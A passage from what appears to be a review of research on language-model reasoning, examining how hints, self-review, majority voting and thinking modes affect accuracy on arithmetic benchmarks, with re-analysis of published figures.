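|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 53.6 | 56.2 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| Up to 2 billion parameters | 33.1 | 36.9 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
| Base models | 53.9 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 28.7 |
| Tuned to follow instructions | 54.7 | 56.0 | 49.9 | 49.7 |
| Tuned for mathematics | 61.8 | 64.9 | 55.8 | 58.3 |
| Commercial | 66.9 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 69.3 |

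On average, an irrelevant hint lowered scores as much as a misleading one, and each lowered them by more than a helpful hint raised them. Most of the drop from irrelevant hints came from the weaker models. Base models, which have had no training in following instructions, lost 25 points when given a hint for another problem. The two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, gained 2.4 points, which could be chance.

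These figures give a rough idea of how reliable a source of hints has to be. Across all 11 models, a helpful hint added 2.6 points and a misleading one took away 6.8. If every hint were one or the other, about 72% would have to be helpful to break even. For the commercial models, which gained 5.0 points and lost 1.3, the figure would be about 20%. So extra hints are probably much less risky for strong models than you would expect from results on weak ones.

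This estimate doesn't transfer directly to hints that a model writes for itself. Gemini knew the correct answer, so its hints may have revealed part of it. A model's own good hints contain only what it could already work out, which limits the gain. Its bad hints may also be more persuasive than deliberately misleading ones, because they come from the same misunderstanding that would have produced a wrong answer anyway. Consistent with this, Hint-before-Solving found that GPT-4's hints improved every model on every set, while the models' own hints sometimes lowered accuracy.

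The part of the solution that a hint covers can also matter. *H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) collects 151 exam problems, each with three sub-questions of increasing difficulty. One problem concerns sequences of points on an 8-by-8 grid, where each step changes one coordinate by 3 and the other by 4. The first sub-question asks which points can follow (3, 3), and the answer is (6, 7) or (7, 6). The last asks for a proof that no such sequence can include all 64 points.

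Tu and colleagues had eight models answer the final sub-question with different hints. The correct solution to the first sub-question raised accuracy by 5.5 points on average, and the correct solution to the second raised it by 8.0. They conclude that a hint helps more when it is logically closer to the final step. But the difference of 2.5 points is only about four problems per model, and it did not hold for every model. One model gained only 0.7 points from the later hint, while every model gained at least 2.8 from the earlier one. The later sub-question is also harder, so its solution may supply more of the reasoning needed for the final answer.

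More hints helped in this experiment, even when some were wrong. When OpenAI's o3-mini wrote solutions to both earlier sub-questions, all eight models did better than with a single correct solution. Correct solutions to both helped even more. But o3-mini was much stronger than most of the models that received its solutions. It got 66.9% of the final sub-questions right without hints, compared with about 21% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The results are therefore better evidence about help from a stronger model than about a model's own sub-questions.

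In an appendix, Tu and colleagues compare Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the final sub-question when the hints were right and when they were wrong. The model got 57.1% right when both hints were right, 33.3% when only the first was wrong, 38.1% when only the second was wrong and 23.8% when both were wrong. They take this as evidence that errors spread from one step to the next. But wrong hints are more common on harder problems, where the final answer is more likely to be wrong anyway. The groups also seem to have been small, since the percentages match 12, 7, 8 and 5 right answers out of 21 in each group. The paper also attributes the hints to o3-mini in the main text but describes them as the model's own in the appendix.

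Another appendix gives some evidence about lost context. As a language model writes, it assigns weights, called attention, to the earlier parts of its text. The share of attention on the problem statement fell from 65% with no hints to 25% with the fullest hints, and the share on the final sub-question fell from 34% to 7%. Accuracy still rose, so this shift did no harm when the hints were right. It could be riskier with false hints, because the model would give less weight to the text that contradicts them.

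### Revealing more of a solution

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that can solve a problem after reading part of a solution can still solve it after reading more, as it should if hints only add useful information. They used problems from recent mathematics competitions and two versions of Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model and an "instruct" model that answers more briefly. They divided the reasoning model's chain of thought into episodes at phrases such as "let me verify". They then gave the instruct model the first episode, the first two, and so on, and checked whether it reached the right answer.

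The instruct model needed no hint on 36% to 50% of the problems, depending on the competition. Part of the chain was enough for another 23% to 33%, and on those problems the model needed about 12% of the chain's tokens on average. On 68% to 75% of problems, success was not steady as the hint grew, so the model might solve a problem after reading five episodes and fail after reading eight. Fan and colleagues think that later episodes can introduce distractions and that a few pivotal episodes matter more than how much of the chain the model reads.

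Random variation could produce much the same pattern. Suppose that beyond some hint length, a model always has a 95% chance of success, so further episodes neither help nor hurt. With one attempt per length, it would succeed at all of the next 25 lengths only 28% of the time. Fan and colleagues found steady success on 25% to 32% of problems. The unsteadiness is therefore weak evidence of distraction unless each length gets repeated attempts. The 12% figure may also be too low, because the shortest hint that works will sometimes have worked by luck.

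Fan and colleagues then trained reasoning models on chains cut off at the shortest hint that worked, which gives some idea of whether the removed reasoning had been useful. On MATH-500, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model wrote 53% less and scored 92.5% instead of 92.6%, so nearly everything it dropped was redundant. Qwen3-4B wrote 66% less and fell from 97.8% to 95.7%, or about 10 more wrong answers out of 500. Most of its reasoning was also redundant, but some had prevented errors, even on problems the model nearly always solved.

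Shorter reasoning seemed to help Qwen3-4B on AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level problems, where its accuracy rose from 10.3% to 20.5%. Fan and colleagues attribute the gain to less overthinking, because the original model sometimes contradicted a correct result or ran out of space repeating checks. However, the scores are consistent with 4 and 8 correct answers out of 39, and DeepSeek's largest model got one fewer question right on the same test. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 59.4%.

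### Longer steps without new information

All of these hints add information to the prompt as well as length. In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to vary length alone by having GPT-4 lengthen the worked examples in a few-shot prompt without adding facts. The longer versions could repeat the question, explain a word in it, summarise progress, write out an equation or check the answer. Each addition counted as one step.

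The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on the arithmetic sets before and after the change. In the middle column, a model wrote the original examples. In the last column, the prompt had no examples, and the change was to add "you must think more steps" to "Let's think step by step".

| Benchmark | Hand-written examples | Automatic examples | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 92.1 → 89.0 (−3.1) | 92.0 → 92.7 (+0.7) | 87.4 → 87.4 (0.0) |
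| MultiArith | 93.5 → 97.0 (+3.5) | 94.0 → 97.2 (+3.2) | 91.5 → 95.2 (+3.7) |
| SVAMP | 82.3 → 85.2 (+2.9) | 81.9 → 83.7 (+1.8) | 80.0 → 80.0 (0.0) |
| GSM8K | 64.7 → 70.1 (+5.4) | 65.8 → 78.8 (+13.0) | 64.1 → 76.1 (+12.0) |
| AQuA | 55.0 → 62.5 (+7.5) | 65.0 → 64.0 (−1.0) | 55.6 → 62.1 (+6.5) |

Jin and colleagues conclude that simple tasks need fewer steps and complex ones benefit from more. The large gains on GSM8K support the claim about complex tasks. The claim about simple tasks depends mainly on SingleEq, where the model got about 16 fewer of the 508 questions right with longer hand-written examples. That drop is close to the limit of what chance in the choice of questions could produce. It also disappeared when the original examples were generated automatically. Accuracy rose on MultiArith, where the model was already slightly more accurate than on SingleEq, so easiness alone can't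 explain the drop.

The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Jin and colleagues report accuracy at the best number of added steps for each dataset. This makes the loss on SingleEq more surprising, since even the best number did worse than adding none. They also say that accuracy improved on all the datasets, which contradicts their SingleEq result.

Jin and colleagues also varied more than length. Writing an equation or checking an answer is a different kind of reasoning from repeating the question, and it could help for reasons unrelated to length. When they shortened the examples by merging sentences, accuracy fell to about the level of a prompt with no examples. But Wei and colleagues had found that concise examples did slightly better than ordinary ones on easier problems, so the effect of shortening seems to depend on what the shorter version leaves out.

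Jin and colleagues also put one false step into each worked example, such as 10 + 8 = 48 in a problem about adding 10 books and 38 books. This barely affected accuracy on arithmetic. A mistake in a worked example appears to do less harm than a false hint about the problem the model is solving, perhaps because the model copies the form of an example but uses the content of a hint. But in problems such as tracking whether a coin is heads up after several people may have flipped it, one false step in an example often disrupted the whole chain of reasoning.

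## Asking the model to check its answer

A model can check an answer in three ways. It can review its own work with no new information. It can answer the question again with its earlier answer in the prompt as a hint. Or it can use outside evidence, such as the output of a calculator or program, or the correct answer. Reviews with no new information have the worst record. On easy arithmetic, using earlier answers as hints does very little harm, but it also adds little beyond what a simple vote among several answers would.

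### Reviewing an answer with no new information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and then answer again, with up to two rounds of review. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent. The last column shows results with oracle stopping, where the researchers used the answer key to end the process as soon as the model was right.

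| Model | Questions | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Oracle stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,319 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4 | 200 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 200 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 200 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Every model did worse after reviewing its work. Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that some of those gains depended on oracle stopping, which ends the review as soon as the answer matches the known correct one, so the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one.

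In one of their examples, a review helped GPT-3.5 correct a wrong answer. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't show up. She invites 16 friends, and bags cost $2 each. The model first removed the 4 absent friends and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave $18. On review, it noticed the mistake and corrected its answer to $24. In another problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day for 30 days, and yogurts cost $5 for 4. The model correctly answered $75, but when told to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake that didn't exist.

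The default review instruction implies that there is a problem to find. After one review, GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.5 points with this wording, but only 0.5 points, or one question, when told to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. Llama 2 lost 18.5 points with the default wording and 4.0 with the milder one. So part of the loss came from the wording, though no wording that Huang and colleagues tried produced a gain.

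They say that GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of GSM8K questions, and that on the rest it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The text doesn't give the two counts, but they can be roughly estimated from the oracle results. With oracle stopping, GPT-3.5 corrected about 111 of its 318 wrong answers (35%). If it corrected as many without the answer key, it must have made about 127 of its 1,001 right answers wrong (13%) to reach its final accuracy of 74.7%. For GPT-4, the same reasoning gives 4 of 9 wrong answers corrected and 17 of 191 right answers made wrong (9%).

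By these estimates, GPT-4 corrected wrong answers at about 5 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. Because 95.5% of its initial answers were right, that ratio had to be 21 just to keep accuracy from falling.

### Harm and repair rates in newer models

Two studies publish the counts directly. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and questions about cause and effect. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer commercial and open models on harder material, including the BBEH reasoning tasks and logic formulas that the model has to make true.

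A third set of counts comes from *AhaPro* (2026), which uses Chinese picture puzzles. Its models revised their answers within a single reply, without a separate instruction to check. In the table, the break-even accuracy is the starting accuracy at which checking would leave accuracy unchanged, r/(r + h).

| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Harm rate | Repair rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
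|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92% | 2.5% | 27.3% | 91% | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35% | 37.9% | 19.6% | 34% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84% | 3.5% | 25.0% | 88% | +1.1 |
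| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 76% | 0% | 74% | 100% | +18.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, picture puzzles | 50% | 5.9% | 22.8% | 79% | +8.4 |

Accuracy rose wherever it started below the break-even point and fell wherever it started above it. This was guaranteed, because the rates and the change in accuracy come from the same answers.

Zhang's GSM8K results include four other models from DeepSeek's R1 series, so we can predict their gains from the rates at which the 14-billion-parameter Qwen version repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones. The predicted gain is 2.5 points for the 32-billion Qwen version, which gained 3.1, and 1.5 points for the 70-billion Llama version, which gained 1.6. For the two smallest models, the predicted gains are 10.3 and 19.6 points, but the actual gains were 5.5 and 4.7. These weaker models were evidently worse at repairing mistakes, or spoiled more right answers,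 or both.

All four of those models started below the break-even point, so the direction of change was easy to predict. Phi-4-reasoning, which started at 95.5%, is a harder case. The rates of the related model Phi-4-reasoning-plus predict a loss of 1.2 points, but Phi-4-reasoning gained 0.5 points, or six answers. Among the nine models that started above 70% on GSM8K, only one lost accuracy, by four answers out of 1,319. High accuracy alone is therefore a poor reason to expect a review to lower accuracy.

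These results still overstate how well the models find their own mistakes. A score of 17% on GSM8K is far too low for Llama-3.1-8B, since an earlier Llama model of the same size scored 76.6% with ordinary worked examples. Many of its first replies probably failed for reasons other than bad reasoning. Zhang also limited Phi-4-reasoning-plus to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and 650 of its 1,319 first attempts ran out of space. A second attempt then helps just by giving the model more room.

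*The Calibration Floor* measured how much of the effect of self-correction comes from unreadable answers. The study took replies that models had already written and forced each one to end in a readable number or option letter. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this typically closed 71% of the gap between the total change in accuracy and the change on questions where both the original and revised answers had been readable from the start. Two much larger models appeared to gain up to 27.5 points from revising their answers, but showed no net gain on questions where both answers were readable. This last result is exploratory because most of those runs had too many unreadable answers to pass the study's quality test.

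### Earlier answers as hints

Progressive-Hint Prompting doesn't ask the model to look for mistakes. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe the procedure:

1. The model answers the question, usually with a chain of thought.
2. The program asks the same question again and adds the answer as a hint, such as "(Hint: The answer is near to 6)".
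3. If the new answer matches the last one, the program accepts it.
4. If not, the program adds the new answer to the list of hints and asks again.

The prompt's worked examples include both correct and incorrect hints, so the model sees how to confirm a hint and how to reject one. Even the bottle cap problem takes two calls to the model, because the program needs two matching answers.

The table gives accuracy in percent before the hints, followed by the change in percentage points in brackets. "Complex" means the worked examples contain unusually long solutions. Text-davinci-003 succeeded the model that Kojima and colleagues tested.

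| Model and prompt | AddSub | SingleEq | MultiArith | SVAMP | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, CoT | 85.8 (+1.0) | 89.7 (+0.4) | 89.1 (−0.1) | 72.9 (−0.6) | 49.5 (+1.6) | 44.4 (+1.2) |
| text-davinci-003, complex CoT | 86.3 (+1.8) | 91.5 (+2.5) | 94.8 (+0.2) | 77.4 (+2.6) | 67.0 (+4.6) | 48.8 (+1.2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, complex CoT | 85.5 (−0.2) | 92.5 (+0.4) | 97.5 (+0.5) | 81.0 (+2.1) | 82.8 (+2.3) | 57.4 (+3.2) |
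| GPT-4, complex CoT | 89.3 (+0.3) | 93.1 (0.0) | 97.8 (+0.3) | 90.5 (+1.4) | 94.9 (+0.6) | 77.5 (+2.4) |

The gains are mostly smaller on the three easiest sets, but the losses there are about one question per set. Huang and colleagues found very different results with reviews, and the number of calls helps explain why. GPT-4 averaged 2.0019 calls per question on the 508 SingleEq questions. That is one call in total beyond two per question, so GPT-4 changed its first answer on only one question. By the same calculation, it changed its answer on at most 2 of the 600 MultiArith questions and 5 of the 395 AddSub questions.

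The second call on these sets was therefore almost entirely redundant overthinking. It doubled the number of calls and changed at most 8 of 1,503 answers. On MATH, where GPT-4 got only half the questions right, it averaged 2.8 calls and gained 3.5 points.

A check can still lower accuracy if it involves less reasoning than the original answer. Zheng and colleagues had text-davinci-003 use a chain of thought on MultiArith, whose problems take several steps, and it was right 93.6% of the time. They then gave it those answers as hints and had it answer again, but the worked examples in the prompt contained no reasoning. Accuracy fell to 80.5%. The same check raised accuracy from 90.6% to 92.4% on AddSub, whose problems are easier.

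### Voting with the same number of calls

Asking a model twice doubles the number of calls, so a fair comparison is with another method that uses the same number. The usual choice is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times from scratch, with some randomness, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

Voting helps when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model is right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote among nine samples is right 73% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 27% of the time. On an easy question that the model gets right 95% of the time, a vote among three samples is right more than 99% of the time. On such questions, voting also avoids the main risk of a review, because no sample can influence another.

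Huang and colleagues compared voting with debate, in which several copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer scored 76.7%. Two rounds of debate, using nine responses in total, scored 83.0%, while a vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. Voting remains a strong baseline, raising accuracy on MATH-500 from 29.2% to 54.2% in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026).

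Pal, Chételat and colleagues (2024), in *Hint Marginalization for Improved Reasoning in Large Language Models*, raise the same objection to Progressive-Hint Prompting. They compared a majority vote among 40 ordinary chains of thought with a vote among hinted answers that used the same number of calls. Across three GPT models and six arithmetic benchmarks, the hinted version won 4 of the 18 comparisons, tied 4 and lost 10. It never won on AddSub. Its clearest success was with GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K, where it scored 91.1% against 88.5% for the ordinary vote.

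In Zheng and colleagues' results on GSM8K, hints barely improved voting when the number of model calls was nearly equal. Ten hinted answers, which took about 21.5 calls, scored 78.2%, while 20 ordinary answers scored 77.7%, a difference of about seven questions. With their simpler worked examples, the hinted version scored slightly lower than the ordinary one for the same number of calls. Zheng and colleagues had argued that hints reduce the calls needed for voting, but they based this on comparing the ten hinted answers with 40 ordinary ones, which scored 78.1%.

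Pal and colleagues propose a way to combine hints with voting. They begin with five ordinary answers. Each distinct answer then becomes a hint in its own prompt, and the model answers several more times with each hint. The program weights these new answers by how common the hint was. In symbols, the new probability of an answer y is

p₂(y) = Σ p₁(y′) × p(y | hint y′)

where the sum runs over the earlier answers y′. In their illustration the right answer is 18, but the first round gives 16 once, 17 twice and 18 once. With 18 as the hint, the model always answers 18. With 17 as the hint, it answers 18 a third of the time, and with 16 it never does. The new weight of 18 is ¼ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = 5/12, which is now more than any other answer has.

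This is the harm-and-repair formula applied to a single question. With two possible answers, repeated rounds move the probability of the right one towards r/(r + h), so it becomes the more common answer whenever r is larger than h. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for a single check. If a model is right 95% of the time on a question, with h = 0.2 and r = 0.4, one check lowers its chance of being right to 78%, but a vote among many checked answers would still nearly always pick the right one.

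The method works well on the harder sets. With the same 40 calls, it raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.5% to 94.6%, or about 80 more right answers. It solved one question that voting alone got wrong even with 40 samples. In that question, ice cream is sold with one free scoop for every two bought. Erin has $6 and scoops cost $1.50, so she can buy 4 and gets 2 free.

On AddSub, the method gained 0.3 to 1.5 points over ordinary voting. For two of the three models, nothing tested on that dataset beat a single answer followed by progressive hints, and Pal and colleagues suggest that simple questions leave little room for improvement. The method also depends on the model being able to use a hint. Llama-3-8B scored 82.3% on GSM8K with the method and 85.0% with ordinary voting.

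### Do the rates carry over to easy questions?

Pal and colleagues also measured how GPT-4 Turbo responds to hints on GSM8K. It gave a wrong answer after 1.79% of correct hints (the harm rate) and the right answer after 31.59% of incorrect ones (the repair rate). At these rates, the break-even accuracy is 94.6%. If the rates were the same on every benchmark, a round of hints should lower accuracy wherever GPT-4 Turbo starts above that. The table compares this prediction with the measured effect of Progressive-Hint Prompting.

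| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Predicted change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 83.9% | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| SVAMP | 92.3% | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| AddSub | 96.5% | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| SingleEq | 96.5% | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| MultiArith | 98.3% | −1.2 | +0.2 |

The prediction fails on all three of the easiest sets. It implies a combined loss of about 13 right answers, but GPT-4 Turbo gained about 6. If GPT-4 Turbo corrected wrong answers at the predicted rate, it changed only about 7 of its 1,461 right answers on these sets to wrong ones, a harm rate of 0.5%. The harm rate seems to be much lower on easy questions than on GSM8K, and GPT-4's small number of extra calls is consistent with this. A rate measured on mixed or difficult questions overstates the risk of checking easy ones. The gain predicted for AQuA also did not occur, perhaps because "near to" makes little sense when the answer is an option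 letter.

### Hints written with the correct answer in view

If a model can't fix its mistakes, it may have failed to notice them, or it may not know how to correct them. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested this on eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When a model got a question wrong, they showed it its own reasoning and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint of one to three sentences without revealing the answer. The model then tried the question again with the hint but without the correct answer.

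The hints raised accuracy by only 4.4 points on average, across two kinds of commonsense and logic questions and three sets of arithmetic problems (ASDiv, GSM8K and AQuA). Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't explain its mistake after seeing the right answer is unlikely to explain it without seeing the answer. That seems reasonable for these small models, though part of the difficulty may be writing a hint that doesn't reveal the answer.

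They also replaced the hint with a bare statement that the previous answer was wrong. This gained 2.45 points on average, so more than half of the improvement could come from a second attempt. The average gain was about 0.9 points on ASDiv, 1.0 on GSM8K and 2.0 on AQuA, although not every model was tested on every dataset. The larger gain on AQuA is unsurprising because its questions are multiple choice, and ruling out one option makes the others easier to guess.

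The same effect probably explains much of a gain reported by Huang and colleagues. With oracle stopping, GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options. If it had instead guessed twice at random among the options not yet ruled out, it would have reached about 87.9%.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan retried only the wrong answers, so their procedure could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. The 4.4-point gain therefore comes only from corrected answers. The experiment did not test for harmful overthinking on questions that the model already gets right, which matters in ordinary use because nobody knows in advance which answers to retry.

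The title refers to their finding that longer hints went with smaller gains. They saw the same pattern in 100 examples of similar difficulty, which makes it less likely that hard problems caused both the long hints and the small gains. But the instructions asked for at most three sentences, and the long hints often contained repeated phrases or invented continuations of the problem. Since a long hint was often a sign that the model had gone off task, the result is weak evidence that length itself does harm.

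### When a check adds information

Checking works best where it is easier than answering. Stav and colleagues' logic formulas are an extreme case. To satisfy "(A or not B) and (B or C)", a model has to find true-or-false values for the three letters. Finding a solution becomes very hard as formulas grow, but testing one only requires checking each bracket in turn. All five models improved on these formulas, and none turned more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. Within BBEH, the average gain from reviewing was also larger on tasks that two other language models had rated as easy to verify.

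Where the model has no such test, a review can be just another guess. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5% after a review. Only 2.5 percentage points of the new score came from questions it had answered correctly the first time, and the other 11 came from questions it had first answered wrongly. A model that could recognise its right answers would have kept most of them.

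A model may also be too ready to accept its own text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes experiments by Tsui in which 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors when told that someone else had made them. If this holds generally, the same check could work better in a new conversation that doesn't include the original reasoning.

Simple arithmetic problems fall between these cases. The model can easily check the bottle cap answer by subtraction, but adding 7 and 7 again is just as easy, so subtraction offers little extra benefit. It could catch a slip in the calculation, but not a misreading of the problem unless the model also reread the question.

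Outside evidence has a similar limit. Huang and colleagues recommend feedback such as running a program against a set of tests, which can show that the program fails even if the model has judged it correct. But a calculator can only check the calculation that the model gives it. In the problem about Christina's gift bags, it would have confirmed that 12 × 0.75 is 9 and that 9 bags cost $18.

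## Tests built from questions that need little reasoning

Some researchers have built tests from questions that need no more work than the single addition in the bottle cap problem, so nearly everything a model writes before its answer is surplus. On these tests, recent models write a lot of unnecessary text but seldom replace a right answer with a wrong one. The large drops in accuracy come mostly from older models and from tasks that are hard to put into words, which are not the same as easy tasks.

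### Word problems that contain their own answers

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, built an early test of this kind, GSM8K-Zero. They took 3,500 problems from GSM8K's training set and cut the final question from each. ChatGPT then wrote a new question about a number already in the text. They had GPT-4 answer these questions and discarded those where its answer didn't match, which left 2,978.

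One problem describes a sea monster that eats a ship every hundred years. Each ship carries twice as many people as the last, and the monster has eaten 847 people in three hundred years. In GSM8K, the question is how many people were on the first ship, which takes some algebra (x + 2x + 4x = 847, so x = 121). In GSM8K-Zero, the question is how many people the monster has eaten in three hundred years, which the problem already states. GPT-4 did the redundant algebra anyway, added up the three ships and answered 847. ChatGPT assumed that the first ship carried one person and arrived at about 2 × 10⁹⁰ people.

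Chiang and Lee gave each model the question alone and counted an answer as redundant if it contained arithmetic symbols. They then reran five of the models with an added sentence that allowed them to skip the reasoning if the question was simple. The last column shows the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Answers with calculations | Accuracy without calculations | Accuracy with calculations | Change when allowed to skip |
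|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.7% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| ChatGPT | 47.1% | 96.6% | 60.7% | +3.9 |
| Claude 2 | 74.7% | 98.8% | 84.8% | +0.1 |
| PaLM | 29.2% | 40.9% | 40.6% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.3% | 87.7% | 46.3% | +18.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.3% | 86.0% | 33.8% | +25.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 88.6% | 80.2% | 36.3% | +26.9 |

GPT-4's perfect score isn't evidence of its accuracy, because Chiang and Lee had removed every question it got wrong. PaLM often gave its answer before calculating, so the calculation couldn't affect the answer.

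For the other models, the difference between the two accuracy columns overstates the harm if they calculated more often on confusing questions. In addition, about 15% of the questions are faulty, for example because they are ambiguous or do need a calculation. When Chiang and Lee checked 250 by hand, about 30% of those ChatGPT got wrong were faulty. Leaving out that share of its errors would raise its accuracy with calculations only from 61% to about 70%, so faulty questions don't explain most of its gap. They could explain all of Claude 2's errors, since it got only 11.6% of the questions wrong.

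The last column is better evidence because the model and the questions stay the same. When allowed to skip the calculation, ChatGPT calculated in 26% of its answers instead of 47%, but its accuracy rose by only half as much as the gap between the columns would predict. The Llama 2 models gained 19 to 27 points in accuracy, so most of their loss was real.

Some wrong answers contained no arithmetic errors. In one problem, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each, and the question is how many slices a large pizza has. Llama 2 70B answered 48, the total for all four pizzas, as if it had been given the question that normally follows such a story. The models may also have seen the original problems in training, which would make this mistake more likely.

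Chiang and Lee suspect that training rewards long answers. Developers of chat models often train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the chat model to score well with it. Chiang and Lee had no access to these reward models, so they used ChatGPT and GPT-4 as stand-ins. Each chose between a long answer with calculations and a single sentence giving the right answer. When the long answer was wrong, GPT-4 still chose it 34% of the time, and ChatGPT did so consistently.

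This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because two models without such training, Alpaca and Vicuna, also gave redundant answers about 40% of the time. However, both were trained partly on text written by OpenAI's models, so they may have picked up this pattern from that text.

### Easy questions with thinking switched on and off

Models with a thinking mode that users can switch on and off allow a cleaner test. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models on a benchmark with easy and hard halves.

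Aggarwal and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick to write questions and answers in 72 subject areas for the easy half. One question is how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. They kept a question only if the same model gave the expected answer all eight times it was asked again. This left 1,327 questions, to which they added 133 from the two easiest levels of MATH.

The hard half contains 60 competition problems and 11 kinds of puzzles that a program can generate and check. The 11 were selected from 100 kinds because a small Qwen3 model with thinking scored over 10 points higher on them than a Qwen3 model more than a hundred times its size without thinking. Since the puzzles were selected this way, the fact that thinking helps on them is not a finding.

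On the easy half, a right answer earns 1 − (thinking tokens)/1,000 points, and nothing after 1,000 tokens. It counts in full with no thinking, for example, and three quarters with 250 tokens. On the hard half, only accuracy counts. If E and H are the two scores, the combined score is their harmonic mean,

F₁ = 2EH / (E + H)

which is closer to the lower of the two. Qwen3-8B gets 24.5 without thinking (E = 95.8, H = 14.0) and 24.3 with it (E = 16.3, H = 47.7), so two opposite faults produce almost the same result. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 71.1.

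A low score on the easy half can therefore come entirely from long replies. The table gives accuracy separately for four models that Aggarwal and colleagues ran in both modes. The last two columns are limits calculated from those accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy without → with thinking | Average thinking tokens | Right both ways | Spoiled by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% → 93.8% | 1,519 | at least 82.8% | at most 6.2% |
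| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% → 98.1% | 1,588 | at least 94.0% | at most 1.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% → 98.3% | 1,632 | at least 95.2% | at most 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% → 99.3% | 706 | at least 96.7% | at most 0.7% |

With thinking on, Claude Sonnet 4 got 0.7% of the questions wrong, so thinking caused errors on at most that share. For the three larger models, thinking was redundant on at least 94% of these questions and harmful on at most 2%. Llama 4 Maverick had passed every general question eight times out of eight but scored only 95.7% in the test itself, so some of the errors on the easy half probably come from chance or grading, and the true harm is probably below these limits.

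Thinking raised accuracy in all four pairs, although Aggarwal and colleagues write that models overthink the simplest queries without improving performance. It cut Claude Sonnet 4's errors by nearly three quarters. Whether that reduction is worth 706 tokens per question depends on their cost.

They did find harmful overthinking in individual replies, where a model identified the right answer and then confused itself with conflicting information. They chose these examples from 128 replies per model and don't say how common such cases are across the benchmark. Models thought much longer when the answer was a number, but four of the five models in that analysis were no more accurate on those questions. Each irrelevant option in a multiple-choice question added about 42 tokens of thinking. So the length of the reasoning depended partly on superficial features of the question.

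Some of the reasoning was needed. One kind of training to shorten reasoning cut a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's token use on the easy half by 82% and lowered its accuracy by 0.7 points. Another method cut token use by 91%, but accuracy fell by 9.3 points.

Thinking mode does lower one model's accuracy in a newer test, *SyntaxBench* (2026), which consists of tasks on characters and strings, such as finding the longest string. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% without thinking and 81.9% with it, while Gemma 4 31B did about equally well in both modes. *SyntaxBench* attributes such losses to reasoning making the output format more variable. If so, part of the 8-point drop may come from formatting rather than wrong conclusions.

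### Grade-school arithmetic and model size

Zhang and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models with and without thinking on arithmetic, dates, logic puzzles and factual questions. They report that on simple arithmetic, thinking mainly helps models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the gain mostly disappears above that size. But their results for the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, don't fit this pattern well. The table sorts the ASDiv problems by school grade.

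| Problems | Accuracy without → with thinking | Words per reply without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| ASDiv, grade 1 | 97.4% → 100% | 47 → 320 |
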